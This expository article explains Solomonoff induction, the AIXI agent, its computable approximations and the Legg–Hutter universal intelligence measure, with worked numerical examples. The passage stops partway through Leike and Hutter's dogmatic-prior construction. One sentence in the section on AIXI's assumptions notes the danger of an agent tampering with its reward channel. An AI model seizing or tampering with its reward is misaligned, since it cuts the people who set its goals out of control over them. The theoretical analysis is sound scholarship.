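# Universal models of intelligence: AIXI and the alternatives that learn from examples and selection

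## Universal models of intelligence and the prediction theory they rest on

A universal model of intelligence is a mathematical definition of an agent that could learn any task in any world that a computer program can reproduce. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed around 2000. AIXI learns how its world behaves and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Nobody can build it exactly as defined, because the definition assumes unlimited computing power. AIXI and several of its rivals use a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, and they differ mainly in what the agent is meant to do.

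In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) argues for a single definition of intelligence. Researchers can always devise a separate method for each problem, but this is cumbersome and the methods tend to contradict one another. He adds that many problems in artificial intelligence lack an exact statement. With unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial because the rules define the problem completely, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not be, because nobody has stated those problems exactly. A universal model might supply the missing statement, and practical programs could then be treated as approximations to it. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) is more modest about the theory's practical use. No scaled-down version had by then produced an algorithm that mainstream researchers adopted,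 and the theory served mostly as a tool for proving things about very capable agents.

### Agents, environments and two separate questions

When someone uses an unfamiliar shower, the person is the agent. The environment is whatever returns percepts in response to actions, which here includes the taps, the pipes, the boiler and the neighbours who draw on the same hot water. Turning the tap is an action, and the warmth of the water on the skin is a percept. The history is the whole sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, from the history. "If the water has been cold for ten seconds, turn the tap slightly towards hot" is part of a policy. The latest percept alone would be a poor guide because the water responds late, and a person who forgets the last two turns of the tap may turn it again and be scalded.

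Legg writes both sides as conditional probabilities. With a for actions and e for percepts, a policy π and an environment μ together fix the probability of any exchange. For two rounds it is

π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂).

Each factor may depend on everything that came before it. Control theory usually assumes that the system's current state contains all that matters for the future, but this framework drops that assumption to stay general.

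Nothing so far determines which showers count as good. *ACI 9 What is Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a model named Algorithmic Common Intelligence, divides the problem into two questions: what is the right thing to do, and how does one do it? Answering the first question requires a standard of right action, which is whatever determines the correct behaviour for a given model. Answering the second requires the capability to meet that standard. Someone can easily have either without the other. A plumber may know exactly how the pipes behave but not how warm a stranger likes the water, while the stranger knows the right temperature but can't work the tap.

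Three answers to the first question matter here. The first is a reward, a number in each percept that measures how well the agent is doing. Hutter holds that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence fit this form, though he adds that outside special cases nobody knows the right reward function in advance. The second is a set of examples. The agent gets histories in which things went right and has to carry on in the same way, as a common-law court follows precedent. The third is a record of survival. Every ancestor of a living organism lived long enough to reproduce, so on this view what the ancestors did was right, and the descendants inherit the result. For the shower, the standard could be a comfort score at every moment, recordings of a hundred successful showers, or an inborn dislike of scalding water. In a 2009 survey of the field, Hutter wrote that AIXI had no competitors yet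 and that one could try to create some. Models that start from examples or from survival are attempts to do so.

Whichever standard a model adopts, its agent must predict the results of its actions or how a series of examples continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist who starts by treating every environment as possible and narrows the possibilities as data come in. Solomonoff's theory provides the method for narrowing them.

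### Solomonoff induction, step by step

Most people expect 9 to follow the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, but Legg points out that the formula 2n−1+(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits the same four numbers and gives 33 next. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that agrees with the observations, and William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest. Solomonoff combined the two by keeping every explanation that fits and giving simpler ones more weight.

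His hypotheses are computer programs. Fix a universal computer, the reference machine, and consider every program that prints a string of bits. A program of length ℓ bits gets the prior weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the number with coin flips: if someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit, 2^(−ℓ) is the chance of producing that particular program. The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x:

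M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit it needs to print x. Short programs contribute most of the total. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). A program that prints 1s forever fits on one line of C, while Legg estimates that one for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. A patternless string has no description much shorter than itself. M therefore gives simple strings more weight than complicated ones, even though it treats every coin flip alike.

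The predictor learns by Bayes' rule. When data arrive, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. A program whose output differs from the data gets a weight of zero, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. To predict the next bit, the predictor averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, using their updated weights.

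The same scheme accepts hypotheses that are themselves probabilistic, such as "a fair coin". One takes a weighted average over all computable hypotheses ν, with weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)):

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x).

This is the universal mixture. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) proves that the two constructions, random programs and weighted averages, yield the same class of priors. Strictly, these priors are semimeasures, which are like probabilities except that the chances of "x then 0" and "x then 1" may add up to less than the chance of x. The difference is the chance that a random program prints x and then nothing more.

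A small case shows the arithmetic. The observed string is 010101, and only three hypotheses are in play, with lengths chosen for illustration.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior weight | Probability it gives to 010101 | Weight × probability | Share after updating | Its chance that the next bit is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternate | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 128/4096 | 0.934 | 1 |
| Fair coin | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/64 | 8/4096 | 0.058 | 1/2 |
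| Alternate six times, then all ones | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 1/4096 | 0.007 | 0 |

The products add up to 137/4096. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the whole share of "alternate" plus half the share of "fair coin", or (128 + 4)/137, which is about 0.96. "Fair coin" started with four times the weight of "alternate" but ended with less because it spread its probability over all 64 strings of six bits. The twelve-bit hypothesis fits the data perfectly but counts for almost nothing, because it is seven bits longer than "alternate" and so has 1/128 of its weight.

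If the next bit is 1, "alternate" is ruled out, and the coin has 80 per cent of the weight and the twelve-bit program has 20. After two more ones, the two have equal weight.

A prior that looks more neutral can lose this ability to recover. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) discusses Pierre-Simon Laplace's prior, which treated every possible rate of sunrises as equally likely. After 5,000 years of sunrises, Laplace put the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. But the same prior gives the statement "the sun always rises" a probability of exactly zero, and no number of sunrises can raise it. In Solomonoff's scheme, "print ones forever" is a short program, so the statement starts with a reasonable probability that increases with every sunrise.

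### Dominance and the bound on total loss

The case for the universal mixture rests on one inequality. The mixture ξ is a sum of terms that are never negative. Delete every term except that of the true hypothesis μ and the sum can only shrink, so for every string x

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x).

This property, called dominance, means that the mixture always assigns the data at least w(μ) times the probability that the true distribution μ assigns, however long the data run.

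To turn this into a statement about errors, charge each prediction −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the bit that actually came. A confident correct prediction costs nothing, a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit, and a probability of 1/8 for what then happened costs three. Since the probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, these charges add up to −log₂ ξ(x). Taking logarithms in the inequality gives

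−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) − log₂ w(μ).

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the loss of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. The gap between them is therefore at most −log₂ w(μ), which is K(μ) bits with the universal weights. This bound doesn't grow with time.

If "alternate" is true in the example, it loses no bits and the mixture loses at most five. Each prediction that favours the wrong bit loses at least one bit, so the mixture can make at most five such predictions, however long the sequence runs. The three-hypothesis mixture stays well below this limit, losing about 2.2 bits on the first six symbols and about 0.1 on all the rest. Solomonoff's theorem, as Legg states it, bounds squared error. The expected squared gap between the mixture's probability and the true one, summed over an infinite sequence, is at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

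The bound on total errors can be too loose to be useful when the world is complicated. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one detailed picture whose shortest description takes about a million bits. The bound permits nearly a million errors, although anyone would expect the same picture again after seeing it a couple of times. In this example, a sharper bound limits the errors still to come, given what the predictor has already seen, to a small constant.

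The predictor also behaves oddly in ways that are compatible with the bound. After a long run of ones, it gives a slightly higher chance of a zero at step 2²⁰ than at a nearby ordinary step, because the program "ones until step 2²⁰, then a zero" is shorter than the same program with an arbitrary number. Hutter admits that this looks odd and defends it by pointing to the computer failures that people expected on 1 January 2000. A stronger defence is that the sum of these errors is finite, even over infinitely many steps.

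### What the guarantee depends on

The proof works only if the true hypothesis is in the mixture, which means the world has to be computable. Hutter thinks this assumption is safe because a physical system that no computer could reproduce would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, the widely held view that universal computers can carry out any procedure that can be spelled out exactly. Even if the source of the data is not computable, the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, the complexity of that predictor.

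Predictions converge on the truth under any weights that give every hypothesis some weight, so convergence does not require a preference for simplicity. The weights 2^(−K), which favor simpler hypotheses, also give a good bound in every environment at once. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that they give the smallest loss bounds, up to an additive constant, in all the environments it considers, but it compares them only with weightings that themselves have short programs. This comparison already assumes some preference for simplicity, so the theorem is weak support for Ockham's razor as a truth about the world.

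Solomonoff's setting is also passive, in that predictions don't affect what is being predicted. Forecasting the planets' positions does not move them, whereas an agent that turns a tap changes the water it then observes. The mixture is easy to extend to agents by having each program read the actions as input and print percepts. The loss bound then covers predictions along the course the agent actually takes, but not predictions of what would have followed if it had acted differently.

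No computer can run the scheme. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) classes M as enumerable but not estimable. This means that a program can produce better and better lower estimates of M(x), but no program can guarantee how close an estimate is. Some programs run for a very long time before they print their next bit, and there is no general way to tell them from programs that never will. Better engineering would not help, because no computable predictor can succeed on all computable sequences. For any computable predictor, a short program can run it and print, at every step, the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The output is a computable sequence on which the predictor fails every time.

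The scheme also depends on the reference machine. Moving to another universal computer changes every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This difference stops mattering for long sequences, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the predictor succeeds in the long run even for terrible choices of machine. Hutter concedes that the predictions can be arbitrary for strings shorter than the translator. On a machine with a very short built-in command for "alternate six times, then all ones", the worked example would give the opposite result. He proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge before the data, so that the string is never short. That works for a forecaster with access to this knowledge, but less well for an agent that starts with an empty history and has to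 act at once. A badly chosen machine can do such an agent lasting harm.

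## AIXI, the agent that maximises reward across all computable environments

Solomonoff's predictor gives the probability of what comes next, but an agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. AIXI, which can be defined in a single equation, takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the universal mixture's predictions.

### The equation, read from the inside out

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts with an agent that already knows the probabilities μ with which its environment responds. Finding its best policy takes a great deal of calculation but no learning. AIXI is the same agent with the universal mixture ξ in place of μ. With a for actions, e for percepts and r for the reward in each percept, its action at step k of a lifetime of m steps is

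aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The symbol in parentheses after each max or Σ is the variable it ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The last sum covers every program q that prints the percepts e₁ … eₘ when given the actions a₁ … aₘ.

These programs are the candidate environments. As in Solomonoff's scheme, only those that reproduce everything observed so far remain in the sum. A percept may depend on the actions up to that step but not on later ones. An environment that involves chance is represented by many programs, each containing its own fixed series of random outcomes.

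The weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) also come from Solomonoff. The formula doesn't rescale them after ruling out some programs, because dividing every option's value by the same total would not change which option is best. For each possible future, the formula adds up the weights of all the programs that lead to it and multiplies the sum by the total reward in that future.

The alternating maxima and sums describe how AIXI plans. Suppose only the last step is left. For each action, the agent averages the reward over the percepts that might follow, and it takes the action with the best average. One step earlier, it does the same but adds to each percept's reward the best average it could then get from the last step. It works backwards like this to the present. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply, while AIXI averages over the possible percepts.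 Hutter proves that this is equivalent to choosing, from all possible policies, the one with the highest weighted average reward over all the programs that fit the history.

### An example with two environments

Suppose the mixture contains only two environments and the agent has two actions, "safe" and "risky". Environment A has a 3-bit program and gives a reward of 0.5 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one. Environment B has a 5-bit program and gives 0.5 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2.

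The safe action pays the same in both environments and so teaches the agent nothing. Playing it for m steps yields 0.5m. A single risky action, on the other hand, settles which environment is real. With probability 0.2 it is B, and the agent receives 1 and repeats the risky action to the end, for a total of m. With probability 0.8 it is A, and the agent receives nothing once and then plays safe for the other m − 1 steps. The expected total is

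0.2 · m + 0.8 · 0.5(m − 1) = 0.6m − 0.4.

| Steps left (m) | Always safe | Risky first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

AIXI therefore explores once m exceeds 4, although it expects only 0.2 from the risky step itself. It explores because it can apply what it learns to the remaining steps, and it stops when nothing useful is left to learn. The equation has no separate term for curiosity. AIXI also explores immediately, since taking one safe step first would lower the total to 0.6m − 0.5.

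The order of the maxima and sums matters. If the agent had to choose all its actions in advance, each risky action would have an expected reward of 0.2 and each safe action 0.5, so it would never explore. Exploration increases expected reward only because the second action can depend on the first percept.

The threshold of 4 is the ratio of the two weights, 2^(5−3). Each extra bit in B's program doubles the horizon the agent needs before it will try the risky action. If B took 13 bits, the agent would need more than 1,024 steps. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can determine whether the agent ever tries the action. The result also depends on the mistake losing little reward. If the risky action in A ended all reward permanently, trying it first would be worth 0.2m against 0.5m for the safe action, and AIXI would choose the safe action whatever its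 horizon.

### How far ahead to look

Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A fixed lifetime m gives the right answer if it is known in advance, but it usually isn't. One alternative is to discount future rewards by multiplying the reward at step k by γᵏ, for some γ below one. This keeps the infinite sum of rewards finite, but gives the agent a built-in time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or a hundred steps for γ = 0.99. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, because people of age k rarely plan more than another k years ahead. He prefers the discount 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the step number k. This discount makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

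Letting the agent's lifetime m go to infinity can leave it with no reward at all. Hutter imagines a worker who earns a holiday of l days by working √l days in a row, and who gets reward only on holiday. With 110 days to live, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. A longer life justifies working longer first. An immortal worker always gains by postponing the holiday again, so he never takes it and receives nothing. Even an agent that knows the rules perfectly makes this mistake, so the fault is in the goal, and better learning would not fix it.

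### What Hutter claimed

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) claims to have "strong arguments" that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". His shorter conference paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, is more careful in its main claim. Hutter expects the agent to be universally optimal, meaning that no program could solve or learn problems significantly faster, measured in steps of interaction rather than computing time.

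*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which appeared in print in 2007, repeats both statements, and the expectation is still unproved. Hutter admits that he has difficulty even specifying what one should try to prove, because no agent can do well in every environment if its first action can ruin everything after it. He does prove that the mixture's predictions converge on the true probabilities along the course the agent takes, and that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. The second result is weak, because a policy can satisfy it and still do badly in the environment it actually faces.

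*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) looks back on Hutter's 2005 book in bolder terms and calls the theory "sound and complete". "Complete" here means that the definition leaves no gaps, which is true except for the horizon and the reference machine. Completeness in this sense does not show that AIXI learns at least as fast as any other agent.

### Prediction, games and minimisation as reward problems

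Hutter supports the claim that AIXI is universal by rewriting familiar kinds of problem in its terms. For each kind, he first shows that an agent that knows μ would solve the problem perfectly, then considers what happens when ξ replaces μ. He usually proves the first result, but often only says what he expects for the second.

When the agent predicts a sequence of bits, its action is its guess of the next bit, and it receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no other observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. It also doesn't need to plan, because its guesses don't affect the sequence. An agent that knows μ maximises its expected reward by guessing the more probable bit.

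AIXI starts with less knowledge than Solomonoff's predictor, because it doesn't know that it is predicting a sequence. When a guess of 0 earns nothing, AIXI can't infer that a guess of 1 would have earned something. Its error bound is therefore much weaker. Hutter proves that an AIXI agent that looks only one step ahead makes at most about 2^K errors on a computable sequence of complexity K. With K = 20 that is around a million, compared with at most about twenty for Solomonoff's predictor. In the proof, each of AIXI's errors eliminates at least one program, while each error of Solomonoff's predictor eliminates half of them. Hutter could not construct a sequence on which AIXI does so badly, and he suspects that a much better bound exists, but he says his arguments for this are weak.

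In a board game, the action is the agent's move and the observation is the opponent's reply. All rewards are zero until the end, when the agent receives the result. Hutter proves that an agent that knows the rules, faces a perfect opponent and looks ahead at least to the end of the game will play the minimax strategy, which is the best play against the best replies. AIXI must also learn the rules, and it needs a series of games to do so because it learns almost nothing from a single result. If an illegal move counts as an immediate loss, AIXI soon learns which moves are legal. It then learns which positions lose and takes longer to lose each game, until it wins by luck or guesses that what hurts one player helps the other. Once it knows the goal, it plays minimax, or something better if the opponent has weaknesses. Hutter presents this account of learning as a qualitative description, not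 a theorem. He adds that a complex game may need more feedback than the final result, ideally praise for about the better half of the agent's moves, since reward is most informative when good and bad are equally common.

Function minimisation means finding the input that gives a function f its lowest value. The input might be a car design and f its cost, or the input might be a molecule and f how far its taste is from that of strawberries. The agent proposes an input y and receives −f(y) as its reward. Hutter uses a small example to show why the agent has to plan. There are two inputs, each with a value of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 16 possible functions are equally likely. The agent tries the first input and finds the value 2. The expected value of the other is 2.5, so an agent that considers only the next step repeats the first input forever and never finds out whether the second has the value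 1. If it tries the second input once, it can then use the better of the two, which has an expected value of 1.75. Compared with repeating the first input, this raises the expected value by 0.5 on the next step and lowers it by 0.25 on each later step, so it is worthwhile when more than three trials are left. Hutter proves that a universal version of this minimiser, given a long enough horizon, tries every input if there are finitely many, but he has no result on how good its guesses are along the way.

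Some of these reductions achieve very little. In the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of towns, f is easy to calculate and the only difficulty is the number of routes. AIXI just searches all of them. Hutter calls the reduction overkill and thinks the method is useful only when f is complicated or inaccessible, such as when it measures how much a particular person likes a painting.

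### How a reward-driven agent learns from examples

In supervised learning, a teacher presents examples with the right answers attached. AIXI maximises reward and receives everything else, including any right answers, as observations. Hutter nevertheless argues that it would learn from examples, and that it would need far fewer rewards than an agent without examples.

He represents the material to be learned as a relation R, a set of correct pairs. For a child learning words, the pairs could be (this object, "tree") and (that object, "green"). For chess, they could be board positions with sensible moves. At each step the environment shows either an example, which is a complete and always correct pair, or a question, which is a pair with a question mark in the second place. The agent then answers and receives 1 if the object and the answer form a pair in R, and 0 if not.

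The examples reach the agent as percepts, so every program that remains in the mixture has to print them. A program can store them individually, but each example adds bits. When there are many examples, a program that generates them from a description of R is shorter. Short programs have most of the weight, so the mixture comes to contain R whether or not the agent has received any reward.

At this stage the agent can predict examples, but it hasn't yet learned that answering questions correctly earns reward. It has to learn a rule such as "take the object from the question, find an answer that goes with it in R, and give that answer". This rule can be short because the program already contains R, so the rule only has to refer to R instead of describing it. The rule therefore adds a small constant length to the program, whatever the size of R, and the rewards need to supply only this much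 information.

Without examples, the agent sees only questions and has to learn all of R from the rewards. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so the agent needs at least about K(R) steps. Usually it needs many more, because nearly all its early answers are wrong and a long run of zeros carries little information.

Suppose R takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rule about answering takes 20. If each example supplies 10 bits about R, a hundred examples are enough, and the rewards need to supply only the other 20 bits. From rewards alone, the agent would need at least 1,000 steps to learn the same thing.

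Hutter presents this argument as motivation, not proof. It assumes that the shortest programs dominate the mixture, that the agent's own actions do not disturb the coding of the examples, and that early mistakes carry no permanent penalty. The first two assumptions are plausible when there are many examples and someone other than the agent chooses them. The argument also considers only information, and not the computing time needed to find a short program that contains R, which may be arbitrarily long.

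In this scheme, the reward sets the standard of right action, and AIXI uses the examples only to learn which pairs occur. If the teacher gave a reward of 1 for every wrong answer, the rule to learn would be about as short as before, and AIXI would use the same perfect examples to answer wrongly. AIXI follows examples only when doing so increases its reward, so a person who can show good behaviour but cannot score it has no way to give AIXI that goal.

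### What the definition takes for granted

The equation and the reductions rest on five assumptions.

- A program generates the environment's responses, or can calculate their probabilities.
- The actions and percepts come from finite sets that somebody fixes beforehand, and nothing else passes between the agent and the environment. Hutter models the two as separate machines that share one tape for actions and one for percepts, while each has a private tape that the other cannot reach. The environment can't damage the agent's machinery, and the agent can't rebuild it.
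- The reward is a number inside the percept, between zero and some maximum.
- Somebody has set the horizon or the discount.
- Computation costs nothing.

Hutter puts the reward outside the agent because humans will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI's only standard of right action is therefore the reward it receives. The agent has no other access to what people meant by that reward, which becomes dangerous if it can tamper with the reward channel.

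The sets of actions and percepts may be finite, but Hutter wants them to be huge. He imagines an agent that sees through a video camera and lives for about 2³² (four billion) steps, with some 2^65536 possible combinations of action and percept. Such an agent hardly ever meets the same situation twice, so a table of what worked in each situation would be useless. It has to generalise, which AIXI does by giving shorter programs more weight.

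AIXI's definition ignores computing time, so a task that needs an enormous amount of computation can still be easy for it. Suppose AIXI has to decode a message encrypted with RSA, which is secure because nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. The instruction "factor the public key, then decode" is short, so AIXI learns it in a few steps of interaction. Hutter regards this separation of learning speed from computing speed as one of the main insights of the theory, because it made a simple definition possible. It also means that AIXI's success in theory is weak evidence of what a machine could do in a given time.

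### How closely a program can approximate AIXI

In his early papers, Hutter wrote that AIXI's action was approximable, meaning that a program could produce a series of trial actions that would eventually settle on AIXI's, although nobody could tell when this had happened. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls a quantity that can be approached in this way "limit computable". It finds that Hutter's claim fails for one standard version of the agent and needs qualifying for the others. It also argues that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research.

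They identify two obstacles. The first is that two actions can have exactly equal values. Either will do, but a program that keeps refining its estimates may switch between them forever. Accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best removes this obstacle. The second comes from programs in the mixture that stop printing percepts. Hutter's original "iterative" definition of value, applied to an infinite horizon, counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, which a program cannot establish on its own. A "recursive" definition, which adds up value one step at a time, avoids this problem.

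| Agent | Exactly the best action | An action within ε of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime, or with recursive values | Open: their bounds don't decide whether it is limit computable | Limit computable but not computable |
| AIXI with iterative values and an infinite discounted horizon | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |

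The negative results for AIXI hold for particular reference machines. The abstract states that AIXI "is not limit computable", but only the version in the last row has a lower bound that rules out limit computability. Hutter's early papers assumed a finite lifetime, so their claim may still hold using a cleverer procedure, though ties between actions undermine the simple one. The positive result matters more in practice: with recursive values and a small tolerance, a program can approach AIXI's behaviour even over an infinite horizon. The companion paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds a limit-computable agent that explores more deliberately and whose average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero.

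A program that converges at some unknown time can't be relied on to give an action when one is needed. Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, a version limited to programs of at most l bits that use at most t units of computing time per step. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. A program could be selected by overstating this estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs for which it finds a formal proof that their estimates never exceed their expected reward under the mixture. It finds these proofs by checking every string up to a certain length. At each step it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that the estimates AIXItl can justify are at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

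AIXItl needs a computing time of about t · 2^l per step, after a preparation that takes even longer. For l = 100, which is less than thirteen bytes of program, 2^l is about 10³⁰. A computer that ran 10¹⁸ candidates a second would need about 40,000 years for one action. The guarantee also doesn't cover programs that act well but can't be proved to do so. And a good program may fail when it has to continue what another one started, as a chess player may when taking over somebody else's game. Hutter concludes that he has reduced artificial intelligence to "(mere) computational questions", but these questions include nearly everything that makes intelligence hard to build.

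In 2011 Joel Veness and others published an approximation of AIXI that can run on a real computer but is no longer universal. It replaces the mixture over all programs with a mixture over predictors that look at a limited stretch of recent history, and it samples possible futures at random where AIXI would go through all of them. Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, by trial and error and without being given the rules. He called this a practical breakthrough that silenced the complaint that AIXI was only a theory. The games were small and the result is now of historical interest, but it showed that the two halves of the equation, prediction and planning, can each be replaced by something practical to compute.

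Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and others proposed in 2023, reduces planning in another way. The agent keeps a mixture over policies as well as environments to predict its own future actions. It then maximises only over its next action, assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) draws on this work to suggest that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's hard work.

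### AIXI as an upper limit

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, uses AIXI mainly as the upper limit of a scale that runs from a system about as capable as a median human to one that outperforms large groups of experts in almost every field, and beyond. Stronger systems could approach this limit but never reach it. Genewein and colleagues define it by average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more, so a specialised system may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. They also point out that AIXI is a learning method, so the fair comparison is between AIXI and the whole procedure for training a language model, or between the finished model and an AIXI that has already seen the same data.

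The report also suggests that training large models to predict enormous amounts of text can be regarded as a limited approximation to universal prediction, because it reduces the same kind of loss that Solomonoff's predictor keeps small. Following AIXI would then mean adding planning. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also concede that the theory of universal agents has not been the main force behind modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build an engine. This agrees with Legg's verdict of 2008. The theory may help explain why large predictors work, although their builders did not develop them by scaling down AIXI.

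## Measuring intelligence with one number, and why the result depends on the prior

AIXI maximises expected reward over a weighted collection of environments, and the same collection can serve as an examination for any other agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a single number:

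Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. The intelligence measure sums V over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1, using the same weights as the universal mixture. It represents goals only through rewards, and whether a reward can express every goal is a separate question.

### Why the total reward has a ceiling

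Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per step. Another earns 0.2 per step for 80 steps while it explores, and 1.0 per step after that. After 100 steps the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. We could compare the agents by discounting later rewards, but somebody would have to choose the discount, and each choice would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter avoid the choice by admitting only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, however long they run. How much early and late rewards count then depends on the environment.

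The ceiling also keeps any one environment from dominating the score. Without it, an environment with a weight of one in a million could give a reward of a billion and decide the ranking. With it, no score can exceed 1, because the weights add up to at most 1. However, the ceiling excludes some environments, such as one that gives the same positive reward every day forever.

### Two policies in three environments

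An agent has two buttons, left and right. A successful press at step k earns a reward of 2^(−k), so the possible rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the first environment, pressing left always succeeds, and in the second, pressing right always succeeds. In the third, called "loyalty", pressing left succeeds from the second step onwards, but only if the agent has never pressed right.

One policy always presses left. The other starts with left, repeats a press that was rewarded and switches after one that wasn't. The program lengths are illustrative.

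| Environment | Length | Weight | "Always left" earns | "Switch after a zero" earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Right pays | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Loyalty | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.133 | 0.156 |

The flexible policy wins because "right pays" has a shorter program than "loyalty". If the program for "loyalty" were 2 bits long on a different reference machine, and the other lengths stayed the same, the stubborn policy would win by 0.250 to 0.156.

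If these three programs were the only ones, AIXI on the first machine would follow "switch after a zero" exactly. On the second machine, AIXI would press left once more after a first zero before trying right. That version of AIXI would score 0.148 on the first machine's examination, so it would no longer come top.

AIXI gets the highest score whenever it uses the same reference machine as the examiner, because the score is the quantity AIXI maximises. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equation. AIXI's first place is therefore no evidence that it is intelligent. The measure's ranking of other agents is better evidence. *Universal Intelligence* places the chess computer Deep Blue below a simple learner that records which action earned the most reward after each observation, because the learner gains a little reward in almost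 every environment and Deep Blue only plays chess. The paper is less definite about people, who may score no higher than some learning algorithms.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it contains Kolmogorov complexity. *Universal Intelligence* suggests estimating it by testing an agent on a large sample of randomly generated programs. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is not straightforward.

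A more basic objection concerns the justification for the weights, which Legg and Hutter base on Ockham's razor. They want the measure to reward sensible choices even when these turn out badly. In their example, a stranger offers you twenty banknotes one at a time, and each time you say yes you get the note. Saying yes to the thirteenth is intelligent, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot you for it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Ockham's razor as a reason for these weights. The dispute matters because different reasonable weights can lead to very different AIXI agents.

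### The dogmatic prior

Changing the reference machine causes Solomonoff's predictor to make at most a fixed number of extra errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such bound holds for AIXI. For almost any policy, the paper constructs a prior under which AIXI follows that policy.

Pick a computable policy π, which may be as foolish as "always press left". Now define a threat environment. As long as the agent does what π would do, this environment produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary universal mixture ξ. The first time the agent does anything else, it gives a reward of 0, and it gives 0 for ever after. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. The new prior combines the two:

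ξ′ = ½ · threat + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is a legitimate universal mixture, because every computable environment still has some weight.

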